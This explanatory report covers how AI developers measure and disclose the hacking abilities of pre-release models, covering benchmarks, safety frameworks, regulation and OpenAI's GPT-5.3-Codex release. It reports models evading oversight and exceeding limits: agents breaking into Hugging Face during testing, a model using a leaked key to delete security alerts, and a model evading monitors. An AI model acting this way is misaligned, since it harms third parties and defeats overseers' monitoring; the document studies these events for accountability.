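# How AI developers disclose the hacking capabilities of models they have not released

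## What developers disclose, and how hacking ability is measured

Companies that build advanced AI models now report how well those models can break into computers, often before releasing them to the public. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, warned in December 2025 that its coming models might reach a level of hacking ability it classes as "High". In April 2026 its rival Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it only to selected organisations, because it considered the model too good at attacking software for general release. More such announcements followed that year. They concern pre-release models, which have been trained but are not yet available to the public, though the developer's staff or chosen partners may use them.

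A developer that announces the hacking capabilities of an unreleased model is both warning of a danger and advertising a product. These capabilities are dual use, since anyone who can find a vulnerability in a program can either fix it or exploit it. The announcement's value as evidence depends on which ability the developer measured, how, and who else examined the results.

### Flaws, exploits and patches

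A vulnerability is a software flaw that could let someone make the software do something its owner did not intend. An exploit is a working piece of code or method that uses a vulnerability to carry out an attack.

Suppose a library runs a program for reserving books, and the programmer assumed that no reader's name would be longer than a hundred letters. A longer name spills over into memory that the program needs for something else, and the program crashes. A tester who causes this crash by typing in a very long name has a proof of concept, an input that demonstrates the flaw, but she hasn't broken into anything. To do that, someone would have to work out an exploit, in this case a long name that gets past the computer's other protections and makes the program reveal readers' addresses instead of crashing.

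A zero-day is a flaw that the program's supplier doesn't know about, so no fix exists. Once the supplier finds out, it writes a patch (a corrected version) and sends it to every library that uses the program. Some libraries install it that evening, but others take months and stay open to attack until they do. An N-day is a flaw that is public but not yet fixed everywhere, and the patch gap is the delay before users install the fix.

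Most attacks go after known flaws that somebody has not yet patched, although zero-days get most of the attention, as Axios noted in *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026). Attackers can find such a flaw by comparing the program before and after the fix and working backwards from what changed, as Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) describe in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*. This used to take specialists weeks. The WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft's fix, and in a 2020 analysis by the security firm Mandiant, 16 of 25 such flaws took a month or more to exploit. Xiao and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, found that Mythos Preview could do it in hours, at about $2,000 in usage fees for each exploit against Windows. A model can therefore be very useful to attackers without discovering any new flaws.

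### Why exploiting matters more than finding

Finding a flaw and exploiting it take different skills, but many tests have not clearly separated them. In *ExploitBench*, Lee and Brumley (2026) criticise earlier tests for counting a crash as a successful exploit, and replace that single pass mark with a scale of 16 steps. On the lowest steps, the model gets the program to run the faulty code, then makes it misbehave in a way that the repaired version does not. Higher up, the model gains some control over the computer's memory, first only inside the sandbox where a browser confines a web page's code, then outside it. On the top step, it runs code of its own choosing.

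Lee and Brumley applied the ladder to 41 known flaws in V8, the component that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Eight publicly available models routinely reached the faulty code and caused crashes. Only one, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, ran its own code, and it did so on a single flaw with the help of OpenAI's tooling. Mythos Preview ran its own code on 18 flaws. A model can also find flaws that it can rarely exploit. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier release, found flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, but Anthropic got working exploits out of it only twice in several hundred attempts.

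The upper steps matter more for the risk of attack. A crash can give a maintainer enough information to repair a flaw, but it usually lets an attacker do no more than stop the program from running. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, also from Anthropic, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write that Mythos Preview's ability to turn flaws into complete attacks was the company's greatest concern and a primary reason for the restricted release. Xiao and colleagues point out that an attacker with an exploit must still find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection.

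### Four kinds of test

Testers measure these abilities in four main ways, which range from artificial puzzles to current software.

A capture-the-flag task (CTF) is a self-contained hacking puzzle that a model solves by retrieving a hidden piece of text. A high score shows that the model has a particular skill, such as working out what a program does without seeing its source code. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) cautions in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that even expert-level CTFs test such skills in isolation, while real attacks chain dozens of steps across many machines. Irregular, a company that tests models for their developers, similarly reports in *CyScenarioBench* that models often do well at single tasks but fail when they must put the tasks in order or recover from their own errors. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*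 (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) accordingly uses CTFs to estimate how much a model could help a human attacker, and complete attack sequences to judge what it could do alone.

A CTF score also depends on how much computing the tester allows. To compare old models with new ones, AISI limits each attempt in its time estimates to 2.5 million tokens, the word fragments in which a model reads and writes. AISI acknowledges in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that this limit understates what the newest models can do. Even under the limit, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved the longest puzzles almost every time, so the puzzles cannot show the full ability of the best models. AISI also expresses difficulty as the time a human expert would need, but it timed experts on just over a third of the puzzles and estimated the rest.

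In some tests, a model must reproduce known flaws in real software. The main test of this type, *CyberGym* (Wang et al., 2025), contains 1,507 cases from 188 software projects. The model receives a description of a flaw and the code from before the repair, and must write an input that triggers the flaw. Success shows that the model can locate a flaw in a very large codebase when given a description of it, but not that it could have found the flaw unaided or could exploit it.

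A crash also doesn't prove that the model hit the right flaw. Wang and colleagues noticed that models sometimes trigger a different one by accident, and *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026), an audit of the full task set, examines how often accepted answers reach the intended target. The same problem arises in ExploitGym, a successor to CyberGym that requires working exploits in 898 cases, with some protections switched off in its standard setting. Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview captured the flag in 226 cases but used the flaw it had been given in only 157 of them.

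Another problem is that a model may have memorised the answers, because descriptions of known flaws and their fixes are on the internet and may have been in its training data. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but OpenAI was suspicious of the result and built a new test from 20 more recently published V8 flaws (*Path to Astra*, 2026). On this test, Astra still ran its own code far more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also discovered and used two zero-days that were not part of the test.

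The limit a tester sets on models' effort can also change their ranking. Lee and Brumley gave every model 300 turns, each consisting of one round of thinking and one use of a tool. They rejected a spending limit because it penalises models with expensive tokens, and a time limit because it penalises models whose provider is slow that day.

A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which testers measure how far a model gets through a multi-step attack. AISI's range The Last Ones has 32 steps, from first exploring a company's network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. A good result shows that a model can carry out a long plan and build on earlier break-ins. Mythos Preview finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later version of the same model finished it in 6 of 10. The success rate measures reliability, but a patient attacker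 may need only one success. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens for each attempt, and scores were still rising at that limit.

The Last Ones has no defenders, and the model is not penalized for setting off alarms, so RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* calls for tests with active defenders. AISI's newest range, Zero Energy, partly addresses this with automated protection on its machines. It also has no deliberately planted route to the goal. Two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run. But nobody was there to respond to the intrusion, as Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The median run of the cheaper model cost $168, which bears on who could afford such an attack.

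The most realistic test is a search for new flaws in current software, where the model cannot have memorised the answers. Irregular's FrontierCyber suite sets goals on real products without planting flaws in them, though a known flaw is sometimes enough to meet a goal. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular reports that Astra met 86 of 226 goals and none in the hardest group. Results still depend on the test settings. In one case Astra ran its own code inside a common browser, but the testers had switched off the browser's sandbox, so an attacker would have needed a second flaw to take over an ordinary computer.

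Developers usually present their own searches as a list of the flaws found, without a fixed set of tasks, so the list proves that the model can find flaws but gives no success rate. One of Anthropic's best-known examples, a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD, came from 1,000 runs that cost $20,000 in total, according to Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release*. False alarms also matter. Mozilla's early experiments with AI code audits produced too many to be practical, according to its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026).

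Outsiders also have trouble checking a list of new flaws, because responsible finders tell the software's maintainers privately and withhold the details until a fix is ready. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, 99% of the flaws it had found were still unpatched, so publishing the best evidence for the claim would have helped attackers exploit them.

### Capability, risk and harm

All four kinds of test measure capability, which is what a model can do. They don't measure risk, which is the harm likely to follow given the model's users and safeguards, or harm that has already happened.

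Safeguards and restricted access, meaning release only to vetted users, can lower the risk from a model without reducing its capability. When OpenAI tested attempts to talk models out of their restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI ran Zero Energy with the safeguards off, so its result describes only capability. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI researchers as saying that a real attacker would first have to get into the network and then avoid or outpace the people watching it. The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* that AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", meaning that the capability may be greater than the test showed.

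Less capable models can also cause harm. Understanding AI cites a Bloomberg report from February 2026, two months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, that a hacker had used Claude to steal millions of taxpayer and voter records from the Mexican government. Testing a model can also cause damage, even if the developer has not released it and no user is malicious. During an OpenAI evaluation in 2026, agents that were supposed to be solving ExploitGym tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

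### Where the claims appear, and who checks them

News of a pre-release model's abilities reaches the public through five main channels, and the amount of checking beforehand varies a good deal.

The developer writes the launch post, or an earlier warning post, and doesn't need outside approval. The post may rest on unfinished work. In August 2026, OpenAI wrote that preliminary test results for its forthcoming Astra were strong enough that it could not rule out its top risk level. Posts also vary in detail. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026), a study by outside researchers, calls Anthropic's material on Mythos unusually concrete for a release of this sort because it names software projects and gives costs. Outsiders sometimes verify a figure. For ExploitBench, Anthropic ran its own models and gave all the transcripts to Lee and Brumley, who checked the results.

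The developer also writes the system card, a longer document that covers a model's capabilities, safety tests and release decision. It often includes outside testers' findings and can be less flattering than the launch post. The security company Socket observed in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that OpenAI's launch announcement left out independent findings of bad behaviour that the system card described.

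In a press briefing, the developer describes a model's capabilities to selected journalists, who can ask questions and add context but can rarely repeat a test. Axios published its exclusive on N-days on the same day as Anthropic's own post, and added that some open-source models were already finding flaws at a similar level. A leak contains text the developer has not approved for publication, such as the draft about Mythos Preview that came out before the model was announced. Journalists may be able to confirm that a leaked document is genuine, but not whether its claims are correct or final.

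Reports to government allow the most thorough check, because an agency with access to the model can run its own tests. The public may have to wait for the results. AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra on 10–13 November 2026 and published its results on 1 December, after the model had gone on sale, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. In the United States, federal agencies recommended independent testing in October 2026, but CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026) describes the guidance as voluntary.

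Developers have reasons to stress a model's hacking capability, which can attract customers and investors and justify restricted access. But they may also want to play it down, because it can lead to regulation and, under their own rules, to delays. OpenAI, for example, held up parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened the safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, has said that the performance of the latest models "does not reflect a sudden jump" in capability.

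## How safety frameworks grade hacking risk

Developers publish safety frameworks that list the capabilities they track and the safeguards they must add when test results show that a model has reached a certain level of ability, called a capability threshold. Each company writes its own framework, and the frameworks treat hacking differently. OpenAI defines two levels for hacking, while Anthropic's main policy sets thresholds for biological weapons and AI research but none for hacking.

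### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers severe harm, which the company defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It has two thresholds for cybersecurity.

OpenAI rates a model High if it removes the bottlenecks that stop attackers from working on a larger scale, which it could do by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets. Hardening a system means setting it up to resist attack, for instance by installing patches promptly and switching off unneeded functions. A model is also High if it automates the discovery and exploitation of flaws that are useful in real operations. OpenAI's concern at this level is that attackers could carry out many more of the attacks they already know.

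OpenAI rates a model Critical if, given tools but no human help, it can find zero-days in many hardened, real-world critical systems and write working exploits for them. A model is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a broad goal. OpenAI considers new kinds of attack the most serious because defenders can't predict them.

Before OpenAI releases a High model to the public, it must have safeguards against misuse, such as training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring accounts or limiting access to trusted users. It also needs security controls while it develops the model, and safeguards against misalignment (the model acting against its developer's intentions) before staff use it on a large scale.

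A Critical model requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. The 2025 framework doesn't specify these safeguards. OpenAI commits to halting further development until it has set a standard for them, and writes that it expects to update the framework before any of its models reaches Critical. It first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026 (GPT-5.3-Codex) and first rated one Critical in September of that year (GPT-6 Astra).

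Both definitions are imprecise. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary from the site AI Lab Watch, calls the High threshold vague and objects that it depends on automation, since a model could help human hackers enormously before it automates their work. It also calls the Critical threshold extremely high.

### Anthropic's policy and its compliance framework

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. That version listed cyber operations as a capability to investigate but set no formal threshold for them.

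Since Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026, the policy has relied mainly on a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets detailed safety goals, and Risk Reports, which estimate the risk from all the company's deployed models. Version 3.4 (Anthropic, 2026) keeps both. Up to version 3.3, which took effect in May, Anthropic's public log of changes (2026) lists revised thresholds for chemical and biological weapons and for AI research, but no threshold for cyber operations.

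The log therefore contains no cyber level that would have obliged Anthropic to withhold Mythos Preview. A clarification of 2 April 2026 allows for such a decision, because it leaves Anthropic free to pause development or take other measures it considers appropriate even where the policy doesn't require them. This lets the company act on a danger that nobody has defined in advance, but outsiders can't tell from the listed thresholds how good at hacking a future Claude model would have to be before Anthropic withheld it.

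Anthropic grades hacking in a separate document, the *Frontier Compliance Framework*, which it published in December 2025 to comply with Californian law. The framework sorts models into tiers for several risks, including cyber offence.

### Google, Meta and others

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, sets critical capability levels in its *Frontier Safety Framework*. In the September 2025 version, a model reaches the cyber level if it helps attackers with high-impact attacks enough to cause severe additional harm. Google also sets a lower alert threshold. A model that crosses this threshold may reach the critical level before the next round of tests, so Google tests the model further and prepares safeguards.

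In November 2025, Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro had crossed the alert threshold for cyber but had not reached the critical level. It had reported the same of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successive generations of models can thus trigger the same alert, which by itself doesn't show how close a model is to the critical level.

Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (February 2025) starts from outcomes the company wants to prevent. One is the automated takeover of a company network protected according to best practice. Another is the automated discovery and reliable exploitation of critical zero-days in popular, well-secured software before defenders can fix them. If a model would uniquely enable such an outcome, Meta rates it critical and stops development. If it would help significantly but not enable the outcome, Meta rates it high and does not release it until the risk is reduced.

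The Chinese *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, by the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, uses yellow lines as early warnings and red lines for risks it defines as intolerable. xAI's August 2025 framework sets its limit on how often a model answers forbidden requests, which measures safeguards more than hacking skill.

### How the frameworks would class one model

Suppose a model takes over a simulated office network in nine of ten attempts when the network has outdated software and nobody monitoring it. On a second network, with current patches and an active security team, the model fails every time, but the testers can't say whether it would succeed with a larger budget.

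Under OpenAI's definitions, this model has not been shown to be Critical, because both routes to that level require success against hardened targets. Whether it is High depends on how strictly one reads "reasonably hardened" and on whether the model found the first network's flaws by itself. OpenAI would probably treat it as High anyway if it also did well on the company's other hacking tests. It did so with GPT-5.3-Codex, even though the simulated networks in OpenAI's tests lacked the defences and monitoring of a hardened target.

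Anthropic would have no listed threshold to apply in its main policy. It would assess the model under the compliance framework and could choose to release, restrict or withhold it.

Google would ask how much extra harm attackers could do with the model. So many networks are poorly defended that cheap attacks on all of them could add up to severe damage. But the model's failures on the second network are evidence against a large effect on high-impact attacks. The most likely result is an alert without a finding that the model has reached the critical level.

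Meta's scenario involves breaking into a well-protected network, which this model has not done. Meta could rate the model's risk as high if the model gave attackers significant help towards that outcome, but a critical rating would be hard to justify. Under the Chinese framework, the evidence would fit a yellow line better than a red one.

These answers differ partly because OpenAI grades risk by the target's defences, Google by the added harm and Meta by whether the model makes a particular disaster possible. They also depend on the burden of proof. The model's failures on the second network would keep it below a threshold that required a demonstration of the capability, but they don't help much if the developer must rule the capability out.

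### What California and the EU require

Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, known as SB 53, has required the largest developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a transparency report that summarises their risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators. In the EU, developers can sign a code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must assess cyber offence as one of four systemic risks.

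SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Its clause on hacking covers only cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, so it seems not to cover attacks in which a criminal directs the model step by step.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet both sets of rules, covers a broader range of cyber risk, including help to human attackers. It has three tiers. A Tier 1 model offers no more than public resources do, or gives technical help with known methods of attack. Tier 2 largely repeats the definition of High and adds that the model gives small organisations substantial new capability. Tier 3 has almost the same wording as Critical.

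OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework is still the foundation of its approach, and its tiers reflect this. The legal definition of catastrophe starts at 50 deaths and OpenAI's own definition of severe harm starts at thousands, but the company uses practically the same capability levels for both. It has not set a correspondingly lower hacking threshold for the legal definition.

Under the EU code, a developer sends a detailed model report to the European Commission's AI Office when it puts a model on the market. The public may get only a summary. OpenAI has committed to considering every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. It won't consider an update necessary if a model's capabilities have not materially changed, or if it plans to release a more capable model within a month.

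The public learns much less about models that a developer uses only internally. SB 53 requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Developers need not publish these summaries. OpenAI applies its governance framework to internal models only "in some cases", and only to the risk that a model gets around the controls on it. That leaves out, for instance, the risk that an employee misuses an unreleased model to attack another company.

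Under SB 53, developers must also report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. OpenAI's procedure calls for investigating a possible incident, then determining whether any law requires the company to report it.

Neither set of rules requires a developer to tell the public how well a model still in development can hack. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that Astra might be Critical, but it could have kept that between itself and the authorities until release.

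### Who decides that a model has reached a level

OpenAI staff compile the test results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders. The group judges whether the model has crossed a threshold and recommends what to do. Top management can accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the process.

OpenAI sets pass marks for some tests in advance, but it doesn't grade a model on these alone. It also applies "holistic judgment" to all the evidence, including the quality of the tests. Its Safety Advisory Group can ask outside experts for their opinion but doesn't have to. OpenAI promises third-party testing only where it thinks a release warrants it and suitable testers are available.

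According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, the Safety Advisory Group based its recommendation on an internal safeguards report, and management then determined that the safeguards were sufficient for a public launch. The public version of the report omits details that could help attackers, so outsiders can't fully retrace the decision.

Anthropic has given outside reviewers a more formal role. Since version 3.2 of Anthropic's policy, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company, has been able to request an external review of a Risk Report. It can also approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. The log lists no power to stop a release.

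### What "cannot rule out" does to a threshold

OpenAI often assigns a level before it has proof. Its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) lists three skills that past severe attacks required: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to cause widespread damage or avoid discovery. OpenAI tests each skill separately against a "canary" threshold, a score that a High model would be expected to reach. A model that fails any of the tests is probably not High, but passing all three does not prove that a model is High, because the tests are easier than real attacks.

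GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three, and OpenAI treated it as High without definitive evidence that it was. OpenAI describes this practice as a safety margin in the governance framework.

This effectively lowers the threshold, because safeguards take effect once tests can no longer rule out the capability, which may be well before the model has it. That is sensible if the alternative is to wait for a real attack to confirm the capability. But it makes the label less informative, because a reader who sees only "High" can't tell whether OpenAI found the capability or failed to rule it out.

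It also makes the rating depend on the difficulty of the tests. Once every new model passes them, the tests can't rule any model out, and each one gets the level by default. OpenAI has since retired two of the three tests, its capture-the-flag set and CVE-Bench, because models had become too good at them. Anthropic has had the same problem with its threshold for AI research. It wrote that ruling out the threshold for Claude Opus 4.6 was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It decided that the model was below the threshold but still published a report on sabotage risk, as it had promised to do for any model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

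OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, used the phrase "cannot rule out" about Astra. By 1 September, OpenAI had made a positive finding.

The strongest evidence came from long experiments in which OpenAI's experts supervised Astra but could not give it ideas. The model took 29 hours to break out of a browser's sandbox, though the experts later found that this build of the browser lacked some of the usual protections. It needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. In a separate experiment, it exploited the kernel, or core, of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

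These results are impressive, but the definition refers to "many" hardened critical systems. Irregular, which also found serious zero-days with Astra, saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The two findings may be compatible, since OpenAI let up to 64 copies of the model work together for long periods, and the testers may have meant different things by "hardened". Even so, OpenAI itself decided that a browser, an operating system and the benchmark results amounted to "many".

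### Whether a level prevents release

Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) described Critical as the level at which models are unsafe to release, and nine months later OpenAI released a Critical model to the public.

This was consistent with the framework's wording, which requires sufficient safeguards but does not forbid release. The first version, from 2023, was stricter. It let OpenAI deploy only models that scored "medium" or below after safeguards, and continue developing only those that scored "high" or below. In 2025 OpenAI dropped the lower grades. Safeguards must now "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and OpenAI judges what is sufficient. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that this standard is almost uninformative, since it would be right for any dangerous capability.

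Another change lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if it can confirm that a competitor has released a High or Critical system without comparable protection. OpenAI must publicly announce the adjustment, find that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the competitor. Fortune (2025) described the change somewhat more broadly, reporting that OpenAI would consider releasing a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one.

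The Critical rating affected how OpenAI handled Astra. After the August finding, the company paused any internal work on the model that didn't meet stricter security requirements, and extended monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI attributes that pause to the Hugging Face break-in, so the rating doesn't account for all of the company's precautions. Mia Glaese, a research vice president who leads safety work, said in August that the company was still "very far from everything running back to normal", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

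But OpenAI only partly halted Astra's development. It continued smaller-scale training under the new, stricter controls, although the 2025 framework calls for a halt until the company has specified a Critical standard. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was still rewriting the framework. The company had expected to update it before any model reached the Critical level, but Astra had already done so.

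OpenAI also had to consider that some safeguards had improved and others had weakened when it decided whether to release Astra. Its *Safety overview* (2026), published on launch day, reports that Astra resisted misuse better than its predecessor and stayed within its instructions more reliably. It also reports that the model's written reasoning had become less useful for detecting bad behaviour, and that Astra could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI judged that the gains outweighed the loss, though the definition of Critical gives no guidance on how to weigh them.

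### Why developers leave room for judgement

Developers have practical reasons for this flexibility. Tests can understate a model's ability, as OpenAI points out, so a developer relying on a fixed pass mark could clear a dangerous model. It could also hold back a harmless model that had memorised the answers.

OpenAI also argues that it can reduce the danger of a skilled model by controlling who uses it and for what, while still letting defenders benefit from its skill. A ban on every model above a certain skill level would deny defenders that benefit. In August 2026, Glaese told reporters that the company's requirements "vary with the level of risk that we see", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

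After the first year of its policy, Anthropic similarly concluded that it needed more flexible rules and a better way of tracking whether it followed them. It had finished one round of tests three days late because its staff wanted to improve them, and had replaced some prescribed tests with ones it thought were better. It had also promised a safety margin based on how fast capabilities would grow, then found that it couldn't predict this with confidence. Anthropic judged that these departures posed minimal risk.

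## OpenAI's "High" warning and the releases that followed

On 10 December 2025, OpenAI said it would plan and test as though each new model could reach its High level in cybersecurity. Eight weeks later it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, and treated it as High. By November 2026 OpenAI was selling several models that it rated Critical.

### The December warning and its evidence

The only measurements in OpenAI's announcement, *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025), are two scores on capture-the-flag puzzles. GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. OpenAI expected later models to continue this trend.

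The scores show that OpenAI's best model had become much better at self-contained hacking problems. They are weaker evidence of the pace of progress, because some of the gain may come from comparing GPT-5, a general model, with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which is specialized for programming.

How to interpret the 76% score also depends on how many attempts the model had. In its February system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI counted a puzzle as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 12 attempts. Under that rule, a model with a 10% chance of solving a puzzle on each attempt has a 72% chance of getting credit for it. If OpenAI scored the December figures in the same way, they measure how many puzzles a model can solve within 12 attempts, which can be much higher than its success rate on a single attempt. The puzzles in the February test were also publicly available, so solutions may have been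 in the models' training data.

Most of the post describes OpenAI's preparations. The company planned to train its models to refuse clear abuse, to monitor for suspicious use, and to hire outside experts to attack its safeguards. It also promised a trusted access programme for people who defend computer systems, and presented Aardvark, its AI tool in private testing for finding and repairing flaws. The same post warned about AI hacking and introduced a product that protects against it, although OpenAI offered to scan some non-commercial open-source projects for free.

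### Two descriptions of High

In its December post, OpenAI defines a High model as one that can either develop working remote zero-day exploits against well-defended systems or "meaningfully assist" with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial plants.

The framework instead defines High by what a model can automate. It doesn't require zero-days at that level, so the post's first condition is stricter. The post's second condition is looser, because a model can meaningfully help a team of human hackers without automating anything.

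A model's rating could depend on whether OpenAI used the framework's wording or the post's. A model that reliably exploits known flaws in ordinary company networks might be High under the framework but not meet the post's first condition. One that advises skilled hackers on staying hidden would meet the post's second condition but might not be High under the framework. OpenAI used the framework's wording to rate GPT-5.3-Codex.

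### How OpenAI tested GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI had described GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.2-Codex as very capable in cybersecurity but below High. It said GPT-5.2-Codex fell short because it did not work consistently enough. GPT-5.3-Codex, released on 5 February 2026, was the first model to reach the company's indicative score on all three cyber tests.

It did no better on the puzzles than GPT-5.2-Codex, so scores on the test behind the December warning had stopped improving by the time OpenAI first applied the High safeguards.

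The second test, CVE-Bench, uses known flaws in web applications. OpenAI gave the models a general goal but no description of the flaw and no source code, so they had to probe each application from outside. OpenAI ran 34 of the 40 challenges three times each and measured how often a single attempt succeeded. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% and GPT-5.2-Codex 87%, a difference of about three attempts out of 102. OpenAI uses this test to measure consistency, which GPT-5.2-Codex had lacked, but it doesn't publish the score it requires. The small gap is weak evidence that the two models belong on different sides of a threshold.

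The third test, OpenAI's own cyber range, showed a clearer change. It had 15 scenarios set in simulated networks, and a model passed each one if it succeeded at least once in 16 attempts. GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12 scenarios (80%), compared with eight for GPT-5.2-Codex and nine for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

Much of this improvement came from four scenarios that OpenAI had just added. GPT-5.3-Codex passed two of them, while the two earlier Codex models passed none. Of the 11 older scenarios, GPT-5.3-Codex passed ten and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max passed nine.

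The new successes were still substantial. In one scenario, the model had to notice that a server was running a modified program, find a copy, work out how it functioned without seeing the source code, and then break into the server. Earlier models had managed this only when OpenAI told them the memory addresses they needed. In another, the model had to control a remote computer over connections that kept failing, which required a lot of guessing and waiting. OpenAI had not seen an earlier model do this reliably.

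GPT-5.3-Codex ultimately failed the scenario in which security software watched for intruders. At first it set off so many alerts that the system stopped it from finishing. It then found a key that OpenAI had mistakenly left in a log file, used it to enter the alert system, deleted the alerts and completed the task. After OpenAI closed this route, the model tried similar methods without success. The model was quite resourceful, but its final result gives little support for the stealth that OpenAI had mentioned in December.

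Outside testers reported mixed results. In Irregular's tests, GPT-5.3-Codex had average success rates of 86% on simulated network attacks, 72% on finding and exploiting flaws, and 53% on evading defences. GPT-5.2 Thinking, an earlier general model that OpenAI had not treated as High, scored 100%, 80% and 53%. Irregular ran the two models with different software, so the comparison shows neither a decline nor a jump in ability. GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of Irregular's longer, multi-stage scenarios. CAISI, the US government's testing body, had more success with long runs. It used the model to find new flaws in real software, and the model was still producing new results after tens of hours.

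OpenAI acknowledged further limits of its tests. Its simulated networks had little of the clutter of real ones, which made the best route easier to find. CVE-Bench covered only web applications, whose flaws matter less to a large attack than flaws in an operating system.

### "Cannot rule out" and "hits"

In the system card, OpenAI wrote only that it could not rule out that GPT-5.3-Codex was High. The same day, its chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly called the model "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" (quoted in Goldman, 2026, *OpenAI's new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities*).

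If a better test later showed that the model was well below High, Altman's statement about the model would be wrong. The system card's claim would still be true, because it is about the limits of OpenAI's tests.

Both statements committed OpenAI to the same safeguards in February, because the company had decided to treat the model as High. If a better test later showed that the model was below High, OpenAI could relax the safeguards without contradicting its "cannot rule out" statement, but it would have to withdraw the claim that the model "hits" High.

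Altman's stronger wording also shaped the news coverage. Goldman took it to mean that OpenAI believed the model could meaningfully enable real-world harm, although her article also quoted the company's admission that it lacked definitive evidence. His wording was also better advertising, since OpenAI was then trying to regain the lead in AI programming.

### Why OpenAI released it anyway

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group found that the safeguards reduced the risk enough to release the model under the framework. Paying ChatGPT users got it immediately. OpenAI delayed full access through its programming interface (API), which would have let customers automate their use of the model at scale.

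OpenAI sorted security requests into three groups. The model could help freely with low-risk work, such as education. OpenAI monitored high-risk dual-use work, such as complex exploitation or searching for flaws with little human help, and required frequent users to verify their identity. It prohibited harmful actions against other people's systems, such as stealing passwords or data.

To enforce these rules, OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests and added two automated monitors. The first picked out conversations about cybersecurity, and the second judged which group each one belonged to. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, when the monitors detected high-risk use, the system could pass the request to GPT-5.2, which has weaker hacking skills. Staff could also review and suspend suspicious accounts.

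On a deliberately difficult set of examples, the second monitor caught 88.8% of the model's high-risk or harmful answers, but only about a quarter of the answers it flagged belonged in those groups. OpenAI had chosen to accept false alarms so that the monitor would miss fewer of these answers, but staff may take longer to notice a real attacker among so many flagged conversations.

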